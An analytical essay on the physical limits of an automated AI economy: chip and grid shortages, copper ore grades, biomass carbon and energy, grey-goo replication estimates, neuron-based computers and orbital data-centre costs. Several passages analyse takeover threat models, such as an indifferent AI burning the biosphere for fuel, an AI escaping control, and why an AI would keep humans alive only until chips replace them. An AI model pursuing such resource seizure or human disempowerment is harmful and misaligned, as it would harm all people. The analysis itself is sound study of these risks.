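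Memory chips ran short in 2025 and 2026. AI processors need stacks of fast memory mounted beside them, and three companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) make nearly all of it. A gigabyte of this memory takes up considerably more wafer area than a gigabyte of ordinary memory. As the companies moved production lines to it, they had fewer left to make memory for phones and personal computers. Advanced processors depend on even fewer factories, mainly TSMC's in Taiwan, and a new factory takes years to build and equip.

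Power equipment was also in short supply. Allgood and Hulak report that a large transformer now takes two to three years to obtain, whereas before 2020 it took weeks, and that some finished data halls stand idle for months until grid equipment arrives. The IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of the data-centre capacity planned for construction by 2030.

One cause of the transformer shortage is the limited output of grain-oriented electrical steel, which is iron with about 3% silicon. Both elements are abundant, but too few mills can roll and heat the metal so that its crystals line up.

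Gallium's supply responds weakly to its price because, as the IEA explained in 2026, it is mainly a by-product of zinc and aluminium. When governments restricted exports in 2023 and 2024, gallium and germanium prices rose by 25 to 30%. Most aluminium refineries do not extract gallium today, but an economy that smelted ten times as much aluminium would also pass about ten times as much gallium through its refineries.

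### When the ore gets worse

Silicon is abundant in the Earth's crust, but copper is scarce. Average crustal rock contains about 0.005% copper, so miners dig where hot water moving through cracks long ago concentrated it a hundredfold or more. The share of metal in the rock is called the ore grade. High-grade deposits are cheap to mine because natural processes have already done most of the work of concentrating the metal.

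Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, collected the evidence on falling grades in an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, his 2026 analysis of how fast an automated economy could grow. (He says that he wrote the appendices with heavy help from an AI and that they are less polished than the main text.) Miners worked copper ore of roughly 2% in 1900 and work ore of roughly 0.5% today. For a metal that makes up a fraction g of the ore,

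tonnes of ore per tonne of metal = 1/g

if the mill recovers everything. A tonne of copper thus took 50 tonnes of ore in 1900 and takes 200 now. Binder assumes that the equipment needed per tonne of metal rises in the same proportion. This sits between two findings that he cites. Across 34 metals, energy for the whole supply chain rose more slowly than 1/g, because smelting a concentrate costs the same whatever ore it came from. For mining and milling alone it rose faster, because poorer ore needs finer grinding.

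Copper stays in buildings and machines for a long time, so doubling the amount of equipment in the economy would require roughly another copper supply equal to all that people have ever mined. Binder used this to estimate how far ore grades would fall.

| Size of economy | Copper grade of the next ore | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining equipment per tonne, relative to now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 200 t | 1.0 |
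| 2 times | 0.37% | 270 t | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 400 t | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 670 t | 3.3 |

Data from Chile give this rule only weak support. Copper grades there fell by 25% between 2003 and 2013, so the rule predicts that energy use per tonne of copper rose by a third. The mines' total energy use rose by 46%, but Binder's appendix doesn't give their output, so the increase per tonne is unclear. It would be 46% if output stayed level, which is more than the rule predicts, but only about 12% if output grew by 30%.

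The rule probably fails completely below a grade of about 0.1%. In richer ore, copper forms separate mineral grains that a mill can float off. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms replace other atoms inside silicate crystals, and a refiner has to destroy the crystal chemically to get them out. The geologist Brian Skinner proposed in 1976 that scarce metals seldom occur in states between these two. Extracting metal from beyond this "mineralogical barrier" would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. The barrier also applies to nickel, tin, gold and silver, but not to iron, aluminium, silicon, magnesium and titanium, because they are main ingredients of common minerals.

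### Would scarcity stop a self-replicating economy?

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's, mainly because mining accounts for only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy much. In his model, if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed twenty times as much equipment per tonne, the economy's growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year. Oil is an exception because its cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, but he expects industry to replace it with electricity.

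Lilley, a commodity fund manager, takes the opposite view. In Fastmarkets' *Copper's new fundamental*, he argues that AI and robots will make raw materials, rather than technology, the true constraint. He has a commercial interest in people believing this, but copper market forecasts give him some support. The IEA's 2026 outlook expects supply from existing and announced mines to fall about 25% short of demand in 2035. Its previous outlook, published before more projects came forward, put the gap at around 30%. This gap reflects what companies have so far decided to build, and higher prices would attract more mines and discourage some uses.

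The amount of copper in the ground is a more serious problem for Binder. People have mined about 800 million tonnes so far. By his own rule, an economy ten times today's size would need over 7 billion tonnes more, but he puts the world's total resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 5 to 6 billion. Nodules in the richest known part of the deep seabed would add only 0.23 billion. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach that size in little more than three years. He concedes that smooth extrapolation "probably breaks down" at this point, so the 3.3 in the last row of the table is not very reliable.

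The same limit applies to data centres. If every tonne of those resources went into sites like Microsoft's in Chicago, they could use about 200 terawatts, ten times the world's present energy use. That is far below the heat limits in the previous section, so copper would limit computers with today's wiring before cooling did.

Aluminium can replace copper in the wiring. An aluminium wire needs 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but it weighs about half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times larger and heavier, which most industrial users could accept. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the crust, and smelting it takes roughly 15 megawatt-hours per tonne. A one-megawatt data centre would need about 13 tonnes of aluminium to replace its 26 tonnes of copper, and smelting that much would use only as much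 electricity as the site does in eight days.

Some metals are harder to replace. Robots would need large numbers of motors that run hot, and strong magnets for these motors contain a little dysprosium. To get it, miners must dig up 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths but store about a tenth as much magnetic energy. According to the IEA, there are also few alternatives to germanium in high-performance optical fibre, chromium in stainless steel and titanium in strong, light alloys. But titanium and chromium are far more plentiful than copper, and a fibre needs very little germanium.

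On balance, Binder has the better argument, provided that industry changes its designs as copper becomes expensive. His model holds technology fixed, which makes his copper estimates pessimistic. It also leaves out the time needed to find and open a mine, which is commonly more than a decade today. Robots and faster permits could shorten that, but probably not to a few months. If the economy doubled every year, supplies of particular metals might therefore lag behind demand even with plenty in the ground.

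Collecting a resource can also be very destructive even when the resource is too cheap to limit growth. At ten times today's copper output, using ore that is 0.15% copper, mills would grind about 150 billion tonnes of ore a year, more than thirty times as much as now. Mines and waste heaps on that scale could cover a lot of farmland that contained no copper.

### What would be worth taking in bulk

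Mining more rock would help little while factories and power equipment limit production. Self-replicating industry on Earth would need iron for frames, robots and machinery, aluminium for wiring and cooling, and sand and limestone for glass and concrete. It would start with the richest deposits. Iron ore is 30 to 65% iron, so even an economy ten times as large would need only about 1.4 times as much mining equipment per tonne, and ore would still be a far better source of iron than farmland.

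Solar collectors could become the largest use of minerals, but they are thin. A glass-covered panel weighs about 10 kilograms per square metre, as much as a 4-millimetre layer of rock. A one-hectare pit dug 100 metres deep could provide enough material for about 27,000 hectares of panels. Even if half the rock went to waste and steel supports doubled the weight, the pit would still supply several thousand hectares. An AI that covered land with solar panels could therefore leave nearly all the rock beneath them in place.

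Industry in space would use similar elements for collectors, structure and radiators. Demand for common matter could approach the mass of a planet only in space, mainly because very cold computers need large radiators. Iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium make up more than 90% of the Earth, so an industry that needed bulk structural material could use most of a rocky planet, though hardly any of it would become chips.

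Machines that placed individual atoms would change which raw materials computers need. They could make strong, light structures and perhaps circuits from carbon, which is scarce in most rock but much more concentrated in limestone, coal and living things. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* lists such atomically precise manufacturing as the last of three phases of industrial growth.

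## Living matter as material, fuel and computer

Living things are a poor source of material for present-day computers. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas compared the composition of the human body with that of the Earth's crust. Silicon makes up 27.7% of the crust by weight but 0.026% of the body, and aluminium makes up 8% of the crust but one part in ten million of the body. By his figures, an adult's body contains about 18 grams of silicon, which is as much as two tablespoons of sand contain and enough for nine large processor dies.

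Carbon makes up about 23% of the human body but only 0.03% of the Earth's crust, so anyone who wanted living matter as a material would probably want it for its carbon. Others might want it as fuel, or want brains because they already compute.

### A census of carbon

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combines hundreds of studies to estimate how much carbon each kind of organism contains. The estimated total is 550 billion tonnes, which could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.7. Plants hold 450 billion tonnes. Bacteria hold 70 billion, mostly deep underground, and animals hold 2 billion.

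The table compares these stocks with the non-living ones. The figures for coal, seawater and rock come from Freitas, and the figure for air is calculated from today's concentration of carbon dioxide.

| Where the carbon is | Billion tonnes | Multiple of the carbon in human bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 0.06 | 1 |
| All living things | 550 | 9,000 |
| Air | about 900 | 15,000 |
| Coal | 10,000–20,000 | 170,000–330,000 |
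| Dissolved in the ocean | 38,000 | 630,000 |
| Limestone and other carbonate rock | about 10,000,000 | 170 million |

The average person, counting children, contains about 8 kilograms of carbon, the same as a block of limestone 30 centimetres on a side. Roughly every two days, people burn fossil fuels containing as much carbon as all human bodies combined.

Living matter has one advantage over limestone in that its carbon is ready to use. To get pure carbon out of limestone, a refiner must drive off carbon dioxide and then split the carbon from the oxygen. The two steps take at least 48 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. Plants have already done most of that work with sunlight. But coal has the same advantage and contains twenty to forty times as much carbon as everything alive.

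### Machines built from carbon

Carbon-based electronics could need very little carbon. In 2019 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a small working processor from about 14,000 transistors that carry current through carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon about a nanometre wide. A layer of nanotubes one nanometre thick would weigh about a tenth of a milligram on a standard wafer. Covering every wafer shipped in 2025 would take about 13 kilograms of nanotubes.

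Machines made largely of carbon would create bulk demand for it. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology, proposed building gears, motors and computers out of diamond-like material by placing each atom deliberately, but nobody has built them. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that the tips of the tools placing the atoms would be too thick to work among them, and that the atoms would stick to the tips. Drexler answered that enzymes already position molecules reliably without such tips. That is a fair answer to the claim that molecular assembly is impossible, although enzymes build proteins in water and nobody has shown that similar machines can build diamond.

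Yudkowsky and Soares rely on technology of this sort in chapter 9 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to end a fictional story about an AI that escapes human control. On the book's website, in "Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?", they concede that the particular technologies are speculative. They are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits by some route. They may be right, but a forest's carbon would have no special value as raw material if that route used silicon or iron.

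Even the published designs for diamond-like machines poorly match the composition of living matter. Of the three that Freitas tabulated, two are more than half silicon by weight. All three need a much higher proportion of sulphur than living things contain, up to 41 times that in the body, and up to 19 times the proportion of nitrogen. He thought careful design could remove most of these shortages. A designer with that freedom could also choose a machine that can be built from limestone and air.

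If the machines were collectors or radiators weighing one kilogram per square metre, all the carbon in living things would make a single sheet slightly larger than the Earth's surface. The shell around the Sun described earlier, which absorbs all the Sun's light and re-emits it as heat at 300 kelvins, would need about 1.5 billion times as much material.

### How much energy is in the biosphere

Nate Soares has argued that an indifferent AI would have a reason to burn living things as fuel. He said from memory that a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day, but warned that he had not done the calculation for years.

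His memory was good. Bar-On and colleagues convert carbon to dry weight by doubling it, and dry wood releases about 19 megajoules per kilogram. The land holds 470 billion tonnes of living carbon, so

energy on land = 470 × 10¹² kg × 2 × 19 × 10⁶ J/kg ≈ 1.8 × 10²² J.

Spread over 149 million square kilometres of land, this comes to 120 megajoules per square metre. Sunlight reaching the ground on land averages about 180 watts per square metre over day and night, or 15.6 megajoules per square metre per day. Living matter on land therefore holds about as much energy as eight days of sunlight. Freitas used rounder numbers, 100 megajoules per square metre in living matter and at most 10 from a day's visible light, and got the tenfold ratio that Soares remembered.

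The same biomass looks much smaller when compared with the sunlight that reaches the whole planet. All living things, including those in the sea and underground, hold about 2.1 × 10²² joules. The Earth intercepts 1.5 × 10²² joules of sunlight every day, so the total equals about a day and a half of sunlight. Both comparisons are correct, but the second also counts light that falls on the oceans and light that clouds and air stop before it reaches the ground.

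The energy stored in living matter varies widely from place to place. A dense tropical forest might hold 20 kilograms of carbon per square metre, with as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in six or seven weeks. A wheat field's harvest holds slightly less than one day's sunlight. Life in the open sea is so sparse that it holds about an hour's worth.

The human share is tiny. An average body would release perhaps 375 megajoules, before subtracting the heat needed to boil off its water. A power station could turn that into enough electricity to run one large AI processor, with its memory and cooling, for less than a day. All human bodies together would yield as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in about 17 seconds.

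### When a few days' sunlight would matter

Sunlight keeps arriving, but a forest takes decades to grow back after a builder burns it. If the builder plans to cover the land with solar panels, the plants will die whether or not anyone burns them. A power station turns about 30% of the heat from burning wood into electricity, and a solar panel converts about 20% of the sunlight that reaches it. At those efficiencies, burning the plants first yields about as much electricity as the panels produce in twelve days, which adds about 0.13% to their output over a 25-year life.

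Soares replies to this kind of comparison that the AI can take both the Sun's energy and the biosphere's, provided that the biosphere yields more energy than collecting it uses. Wood easily meets this condition, because harvesting and transporting timber uses only a few per cent of the energy it contains.

Machine time is a stricter test, but early on, wood may pass it as well. A 20-tonne forestry harvester can cut about 20 cubic metres of timber an hour, which supplies close to 50 megawatts of heat. The same weight of glass-covered solar panels delivers about 70 kilowatts of electricity. This comparison overstates wood's advantage several times over, because the boilers, turbines and lorries needed to use the wood weigh far more than the harvester. Still, a standing forest is a large store of energy that an industry short of machines could tap with little equipment.

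Burning all living matter would meet the world's present energy demand for about 33 years. That would be a significant supply for an industry of today's size, but the world's coal contains many times more energy, is denser, and burns in much the same equipment. If industry used energy at 1% of the rate at which the Earth absorbs sunlight, the biosphere would last less than seven months. At 10%, it would last three weeks. Living matter would therefore be most useful as fuel while industry is small, when better fuels are available, and would add very little once industry is large enough to burn it all quickly.

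Soares was thinking about reaching distant galaxies. The expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies permanently out of reach, so an AI that launched its probes slightly sooner would reach slightly more of them. An AI that wanted to reach as many as possible might care about twelve days, but one that wanted a steady supply of computing on Earth probably would not, unless the twelve days decided a contest with a rival.

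### Machines that eat living things

Freitas asked how quickly tiny self-copying machines could consume the biosphere. He called this process ecophagy, meaning the eating of an ecosystem, though many people know the idea as "grey goo". The machines would take carbon and energy from living matter and use them to build copies of themselves.

He estimated that the smallest plausible machine would contain about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. If nothing slowed the growth, the time needed would be

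t = τ ln(M / M₀),

where τ is the copying time, M₀ the mass of the first machine and M the final mass. Growing from one machine of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms to the 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon that Freitas assigned to the biosphere is a 7 × 10³²-fold increase. Its natural logarithm is about 76, so the process would take 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

Machines released in one place and spread by the wind would need about a month to reach the whole planet. An attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut that to 40 minutes.

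Heat imposes a much tighter limit. Following Drexler, Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machine would give off about 100 megajoules. If the machines converted the whole biosphere in two hours, this heat would incinerate the biomass they were feeding on. Heat would start to constrain them after they had converted about 0.001% of living matter, so the last seventeen or so doublings would have to go slowly. Those doublings would take seven months if the planet warmed by about 19 °C, or about 20 months if warming were limited to 4 °C, which Freitas considered close to the point of immediate detection. He concluded that people would have time to notice and respond.

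Hal Finney, a cryptographer and programmer, replied within weeks in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney 2000), praising the numbers but rejecting the conclusion. He argued that the 20 months assumes machines could try to eat the entire biosphere without anyone noticing, which he considered absurd even if their heat went undetected. He also objected to the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had meant it for designs that weren't optimized to save energy, and Freitas's own paper gives a figure of about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon for plants. At 10 megajoules, the seven months would shrink to three weeks.

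The 20-month estimate also implies the release of more energy than living matter contains. By Freitas's formula, a planet 4 °C warmer radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more than before. Over 20 months that adds up to 5 × 10²³ joules, about 25 times the energy in all living matter. It is also five times Freitas's own estimate of the energy in the biosphere, 10²³ joules, which is too high because he applied the value for dry wood to wet tissue. Machines feeding on living matter could release all its chemical energy in about 24 days without warming the planet by more than 4 °C.

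Machines that copied themselves out of living matter would run short of fuel. Burning living matter yields about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, but building a kilogram of diamond-like machine takes about 133, of which 100 are lost as heat and 33 are stored in the diamond. On those figures, the machines could turn less than a third of the carbon into copies of themselves and would have to burn the rest. Freitas recognised that chemical energy alone might not be enough to convert all the carbon. Sunlight could supply the missing energy, with little extra warming.

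The heat limit is real, but it allows a process lasting weeks, and nobody knows how to build the machines that process would need. Freitas thought they would be hard to design and very unlikely to arise by accident. In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that a nanotechnology industry would have no use for machines that gather raw materials from the environment, because a fixed factory supplied with a few pure chemicals would be simpler and more efficient than a machine that could digest bark, bone and fungus. This is a good reason not to expect such machines from ordinary commerce or from an AI whose only goal is manufacturing, but it doesn't apply to an AI whose goal is to destroy living things.

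As a defence, Freitas suggested that 10²¹ tiny robots could inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year. Finney noted that such sophisticated defenders were mismatched with attackers less efficient than grass. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book, Freitas and Ralph Merkle argued that countermeasures were feasible but would take significant effort, and that trying to block the research would mainly hold back the responsible groups who might develop countermeasures. None of these defences would help against an indifferent AI with full control of the Earth, since by assumption nobody would be left to mount them.

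Freitas also considered machines that do not consume living things. One kind would use rock and sunlight. These machines would match the weight of the biosphere in about 2.6 years, after using up roughly the top centimetre of the land. Another kind would float in the air and build themselves mostly from carbon dioxide. They could block the Sun using 0.2% of the carbon in the atmosphere, or less if they were very small. He calculated that a single machine could multiply enough to do this in about two days if winds did not limit its spread.

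The airborne machines would be more dangerous to life, even though they take almost nothing from it. Consuming the biosphere would also be an odd use for such a technology, because an AI that could make machines multiply this fast could spread them as solar collectors, which would soon gather more energy than living matter contains. Drexler warned in 1986 that artificial "leaves" no better than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real plants.

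### Brains and chips

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. It is hard to say how much computing it does with that power, because brains do not perform the kind of operations that engineers count. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to do what a brain does, within a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. His middle figure equals 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. The Rubin site that NVIDIA advertises performs 1.6 × 10¹² at 16-bit precision, so on that estimate the brain is about thirty times more efficient. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range it is about three times less efficient, and at the top about three thousand times more.

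If chips kept improving by 40% a year, they would close a thirtyfold gap in about ten years. The estimated ceiling for ordinary chips is almost a hundred times better than Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, although the ceiling is based on simpler four-bit operations.

But a brain needs a body, which uses about 100 watts of food energy. A hectare of wheat yields four tonnes of grain, enough energy for about twenty people, or one person per 500 square metres. Solar panels on the same 500 square metres would deliver about 15 kilowatts. With that power, Rubin processors could perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 25 times Carlsmith's middle estimate for a brain. Chips therefore already compute more than brains per unit of land, unless the true figure for the brain lies near the top of his range.

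Making food in vats from electricity and carbon dioxide would narrow the gap. If a fifth of the electricity ended up as food energy, feeding a person would take 500 watts. Processors running on the same 500 watts would do about as much computation as the brain, and more once chips improved.

### Growing neurons on chips

Some companies are trying to use the efficiency of neurons without the rest of the body. Cortical Labs, an Australian start-up, sells a shoebox-sized computer called the CL1 in which human neurons grow on a silicon chip. Electrodes on the chip send signals to the cells and record their responses (Euronews, 2026), and the machine feeds the cells a nutrient-rich liquid. The company turns donated blood cells into stem cells, then grows the neurons from those.

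Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells* describes a site that opened in March 2026, after the company behind it spent several months installing machines. The site has 120 CL1 machines, each of which contains around 200,000 neurons and draws 30 watts. A developer working with the company needed only days to teach the neurons to play the video game Doom. The neurons can find enemies and shoot, but their character often dies, and the company's chief scientist compares them to a beginner who has never seen a computer.

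Singapore followed in August. *A data centre rack running on living neurons* (Stan, 2026) reports that the National University of Singapore, Cortical Labs and the data-centre operator DayOne had switched on a rack of 20 machines, each using about 25 watts by the company's account. The rack contains 16 million neurons, according to *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (IO+, 2026). That would be 800,000 per machine, four times the figure for Melbourne.

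These machines are not yet as efficient as the brain. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each uses roughly a quarter of a billionth of a watt. Taking the higher count for Singapore, the rack uses 31 millionths of a watt per neuron, about 130,000 times as much. Nearly all of that power must go to the electronics and life support. At that rate, a brain's worth of neurons would need 2.7 megawatts. It would also need over 100,000 machines, which would cost nearly $4 billion at the $35,000 each quoted in TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). Larger cultures would spread the overheads over more cells, but thick tissue needs something like blood vessels to keep its centre alive, which small cultures on a chip do not.

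The company's founder, Hon Weng Chong, told Information Age that the cells are also laborious to keep alive. Staff replace the tubing every five to six months, and some cells have survived for 500 days. He does not expect the technology to replace silicon and sees more promise in using it in robots and drones. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) puts any challenge to mainstream chips years or decades away.

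### Would an AI keep existing brains?

If neurons did become good hardware, an AI could grow them from a blood sample, in whatever arrangement suited the task, so it would not need the brains already inside people. Decades of experience have set the connections in an adult brain, and nobody knows how to load a program into it. The person can report results only as fast as they can speak or type. The brain also sleeps, ages, and cannot be copied.

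For now, though, human brains may do more computing than all the world's chips. At Carlsmith's middle estimate, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁴ operations per second. If every data centre in the world used Rubin processors, their combined electricity supply would support about 8 × 10²² operations per second. An AI that destroyed humanity today would lose perhaps a hundred times more computing than it kept, along with the people who run the chip factories. If the chip industry's total computing capacity doubled every year, it would close a hundredfold gap in about seven years.

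During those years an AI would have a practical reason to keep people alive, because it would need their work and knowledge. It could get these only by persuading, paying or forcing people to think about its problems. Once chips could do the same thinking for less than it costs to feed a person, brains would no longer have value as hardware, and people would need some other protection.

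## What a computing site costs on Earth, in orbit and on other bodies

A kilowatt of chips does the same work wherever it runs, so a single formula can compare every site where an AI economy might build. For a kilowatt of computing,

cost per year = [(H + P + Q + mL) / N + R] / u + D

H is the price of the chips and memory, P of the power equipment and Q of the cooling. The builder carries m kilograms to the site at L dollars per kilogram. The equipment lasts N years and costs R a year to run, including repairs and any electricity the owner buys. The chips do useful work for a fraction u of the time, and u falls if they often break or stand idle. D is what a user loses because data arrives late or moves too slowly between machines. At the same site, D can be zero for one job and prohibitive for another.

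The formula leaves out interest, which would add more to the cost of sites where most of the spending comes at the start. H will be about the same everywhere until someone makes chips away from Earth, so the cost differences between sites depend mainly on the other terms.

### Earth

A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $35 to 60 billion to build, including chips, and about $0.9 billion a year to run, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026). Electricity accounts for roughly $0.6 billion of the annual running cost. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, one kilowatt of continuous power costs about $525 a year.

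The buildings, transformers and chillers cost far more than the electricity. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) puts them at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, excluding the computers. But they can outlast several generations of chips. Equipment that costs $20,000 per kilowatt and lasts twenty years adds $1,000 a year, so the site and its power together cost around $1,500 per kilowatt each year.

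Transport on Earth costs almost nothing, so the weight of the computing equipment hardly matters. Air and water carry off the heat, and a technician can replace a failed chip in an afternoon.

Night handicaps a ground site less than it might seem, because orbit's extra sunlight mostly saves panels, which are cheap. A ground site running on sunlight alone would need about 33 square metres of ordinary panels per kilowatt, against about 4 in orbit, plus a battery to last until morning. At roughly a dollar per watt of peak output and $150 per kilowatt-hour of storage, the panels and battery would cost around $9,000 per kilowatt. Spread over their lifetimes, this comes to about $400 a year, although cloudy winters would raise it.

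Much of the appeal of orbit is that computing sites there don't have to wait for a grid connection. That wait may get longer on Earth. Turyshev cites projections that American data centres will draw an average of 37 to 66 gigawatts by 2028, up from 20 in 2023. Self-replicating industry could quickly build its own power plants and transformers. It would then be limited by land and by how much heat the planet can shed, but owners wouldn't pay for using up either unless somebody charged them.

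### The launch bill

In October 2025 Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, claimed that within two or three years space would be the cheapest place to run AI. He imagined satellites that supply 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, or one kilowatt per 10 kilograms. If launch costs $200 per kilogram, launching a kilowatt of computing costs $2,000, the same as powering it on the ground for 3.8 years at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. A satellite that lasts five years would therefore be cheaper than computing on the ground if launch and electricity were the only costs that differed.

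Real satellites weigh more than Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Van Berkel uses that figure in his own launch estimate, although his numbers for the two latest models of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites work out at 20. Turyshev, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculated the weight part by part. For each megawatt of computing, he allows 5,640 square metres of solar panels and 2,500 of radiators, which together weigh 29 kilograms per kilowatt. The frame, engines, shielding and chip housings bring the total to between 34 and 59 kilograms per kilowatt.

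| Weight per kilowatt | Launch cost per kilowatt at $2,700/kg | At $200/kg | Launch price that equals five years of ground power at 6 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (Musk's plan) | $27,000 | $2,000 | $260/kg |
| 20 kg (recent Starlink satellites) | $54,000 | $4,000 | $130/kg |
| 40 kg (Turyshev, rounded) | $108,000 | $8,000 | $66/kg |

Google's study of its own scheme, Project Suncatcher, gives a more favourable estimate. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues calculate that launching a recent Starlink satellite at $200 per kilogram would cost $810 per kilowatt for each year of its life. They estimate that American data centres spend $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year on power. The launch cost falls within that range, but it doesn't include the price of the satellite, and the researchers state that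 their study is not a complete economic analysis.

Turyshev includes the cost of building the satellite and finds that, at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launch and construction together must cost less than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to match the ground equipment they replace. Even this limit favors orbit in one way, because it compares a satellite that burns up after about five years with buildings that may last twenty. Using the $1,500 a year worked out above, the limit falls to about $190 per kilogram. It rises to $500 where ground power costs $3,000 a year.

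A launch price of $200 per kilogram would therefore leave between zero and a few hundred dollars per kilogram for building the spacecraft. A family car sells for around $20 per kilogram, so mass production might make spacecraft cheap enough, but no satellite maker has come close to a car factory's output.

### What launch costs now, and how far it could fall

Galinger (2026), in *Starship's real test may begin after launch*, puts launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9, the rocket that launches most satellites, at about $2,700 per kilogram. The average across all rockets is higher. Herald Business' *From an apartment to a few cars* reports a study by the economists Alessio Terzi and Francesco Nicoli of 4,405 launches since 1960. The average price fell from $87,023 per kilogram to $3,868 in 2025, or by 21.2% each time the total mass launched doubled. If launches keep growing at their recent pace, the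 economists expect the average to reach $1,600 by 2030 and $300 by 2040.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use a similar learning rate, about 20% per doubling, and project a launch price of $200 per kilogram by around 2035. To reach that price, SpaceX would have to launch another 370,000 tonnes, which would take about 1,800 flights of Starship, its new and much larger rocket. At 20 kilograms per kilowatt, that tonnage would provide 18 gigawatts of orbiting computers. If computing satellites accounted for most launch demand, their owners would have to pay more than $200 per kilogram to launch nearly all of those 18 gigawatts.

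The Google team also estimated Starship's cost from its parts and fuel. A launch would cost SpaceX up to $60 per kilogram if it used every component ten times, and up to $15 if it used each one a hundred times. Fuel alone would cost about $8 per kilogram, however often the components were reused. SpaceX can charge outside customers several times what a launch costs it while it has few rivals.

Starship had not reached orbit when Google published its study. It first did so on 28 September 2026, carrying 26 Starlink satellites. Freedom Bunker's *Changes Everything* (2026) reports that in November SpaceX caught a returning upper stage with its launch tower for the first time, and that Musk predicted propellant costs below $500,000 a flight and payloads above 200 tons. He had given the same propellant figure in 2020. The 26 satellites, at about two tonnes each, weighed roughly a quarter of the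 predicted payload.

Energy is a very small part of these prices. By Musk's figures, a Starship carries about 5 kilograms of methane for each kilogram of payload, and burning it releases some 260 megajoules. A satellite that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt would generate as much energy as its launch used in about four months. Most of today's launch price covers hardware and people, so self-replicating industry could greatly reduce the price of both the launch and the satellite. Orbital computing might therefore become cheap in an automated economy even if it never becomes cheap for SpaceX's investors.

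### Where the projects stood in late 2026

Google launched a Suncatcher test satellite on 1 October 2026. It carries four of the company's AI chips, but its panels supply only about a kilowatt, so it runs one chip at a time for about 20 minutes, according to ETV Bharat's *Google's Space Satellite Runs AI In Orbit For The First Time* (2026). At the end of the month, Google announced that one of the chips had answered its first prompt. The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026) says two more satellites will test laser links in 2027, and that Google is designing for a system that would be economical in the 2030s.

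SpaceX's plan is far larger. The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre* reported that the American communications regulator, the FCC, allowed the company to launch up to a million data-centre satellites on 25 November 2026. The licence requires a tenth of the fleet by 2035 and all of it by 2040. Musk has promised the first satellite for late 2027. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* gives an average of 175 kilowatts of computing per satellite, so the full fleet would draw 175 gigawatts, about three times as much power as all the world's data centres drew in 2025.

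The permit is weak evidence that the plan will be profitable, because the FCC said that commercial viability was not its concern. When SpaceX filed to sell shares in May 2026, it told investors that launching 100 gigawatts a year depends on "unproven or new innovations" and that the timeline may be impossible to determine.

If each of the million satellites weighed 3.5 to 7 tonnes (20 to 40 kilograms per kilowatt) and lasted five years, SpaceX would have to launch 0.7 to 1.4 million tonnes a year to replace them. That is ten to twenty Starship flights a day, each carrying 200 tonnes. The same mass of old satellites would burn up in the atmosphere each year. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which burning 10,000 tonnes of satellites a year left enough aluminium oxide at high altitude to change temperatures there by 1.5 kelvins. The fleet would burn up 70 to 140 times as much, so computing in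 orbit would still affect the Earth.

### Radiators, radiation and repair

Engineers who have calculated how to cool computers in space treat it as a matter of weight, though critics often say the lack of air makes cooling impossible. Turyshev's radiators add 12.5 kilograms per kilowatt when they run at 350 kelvins (77 °C). Hotter radiators could be smaller, but the chips have to be hotter still for heat to flow outward. Small meteoroids and debris will also puncture some of the coolant loops, so designers must divide the loops into sections with valves, which adds weight. Van Berkel thinks a 100-kilowatt satellite could be cooled without pumps.

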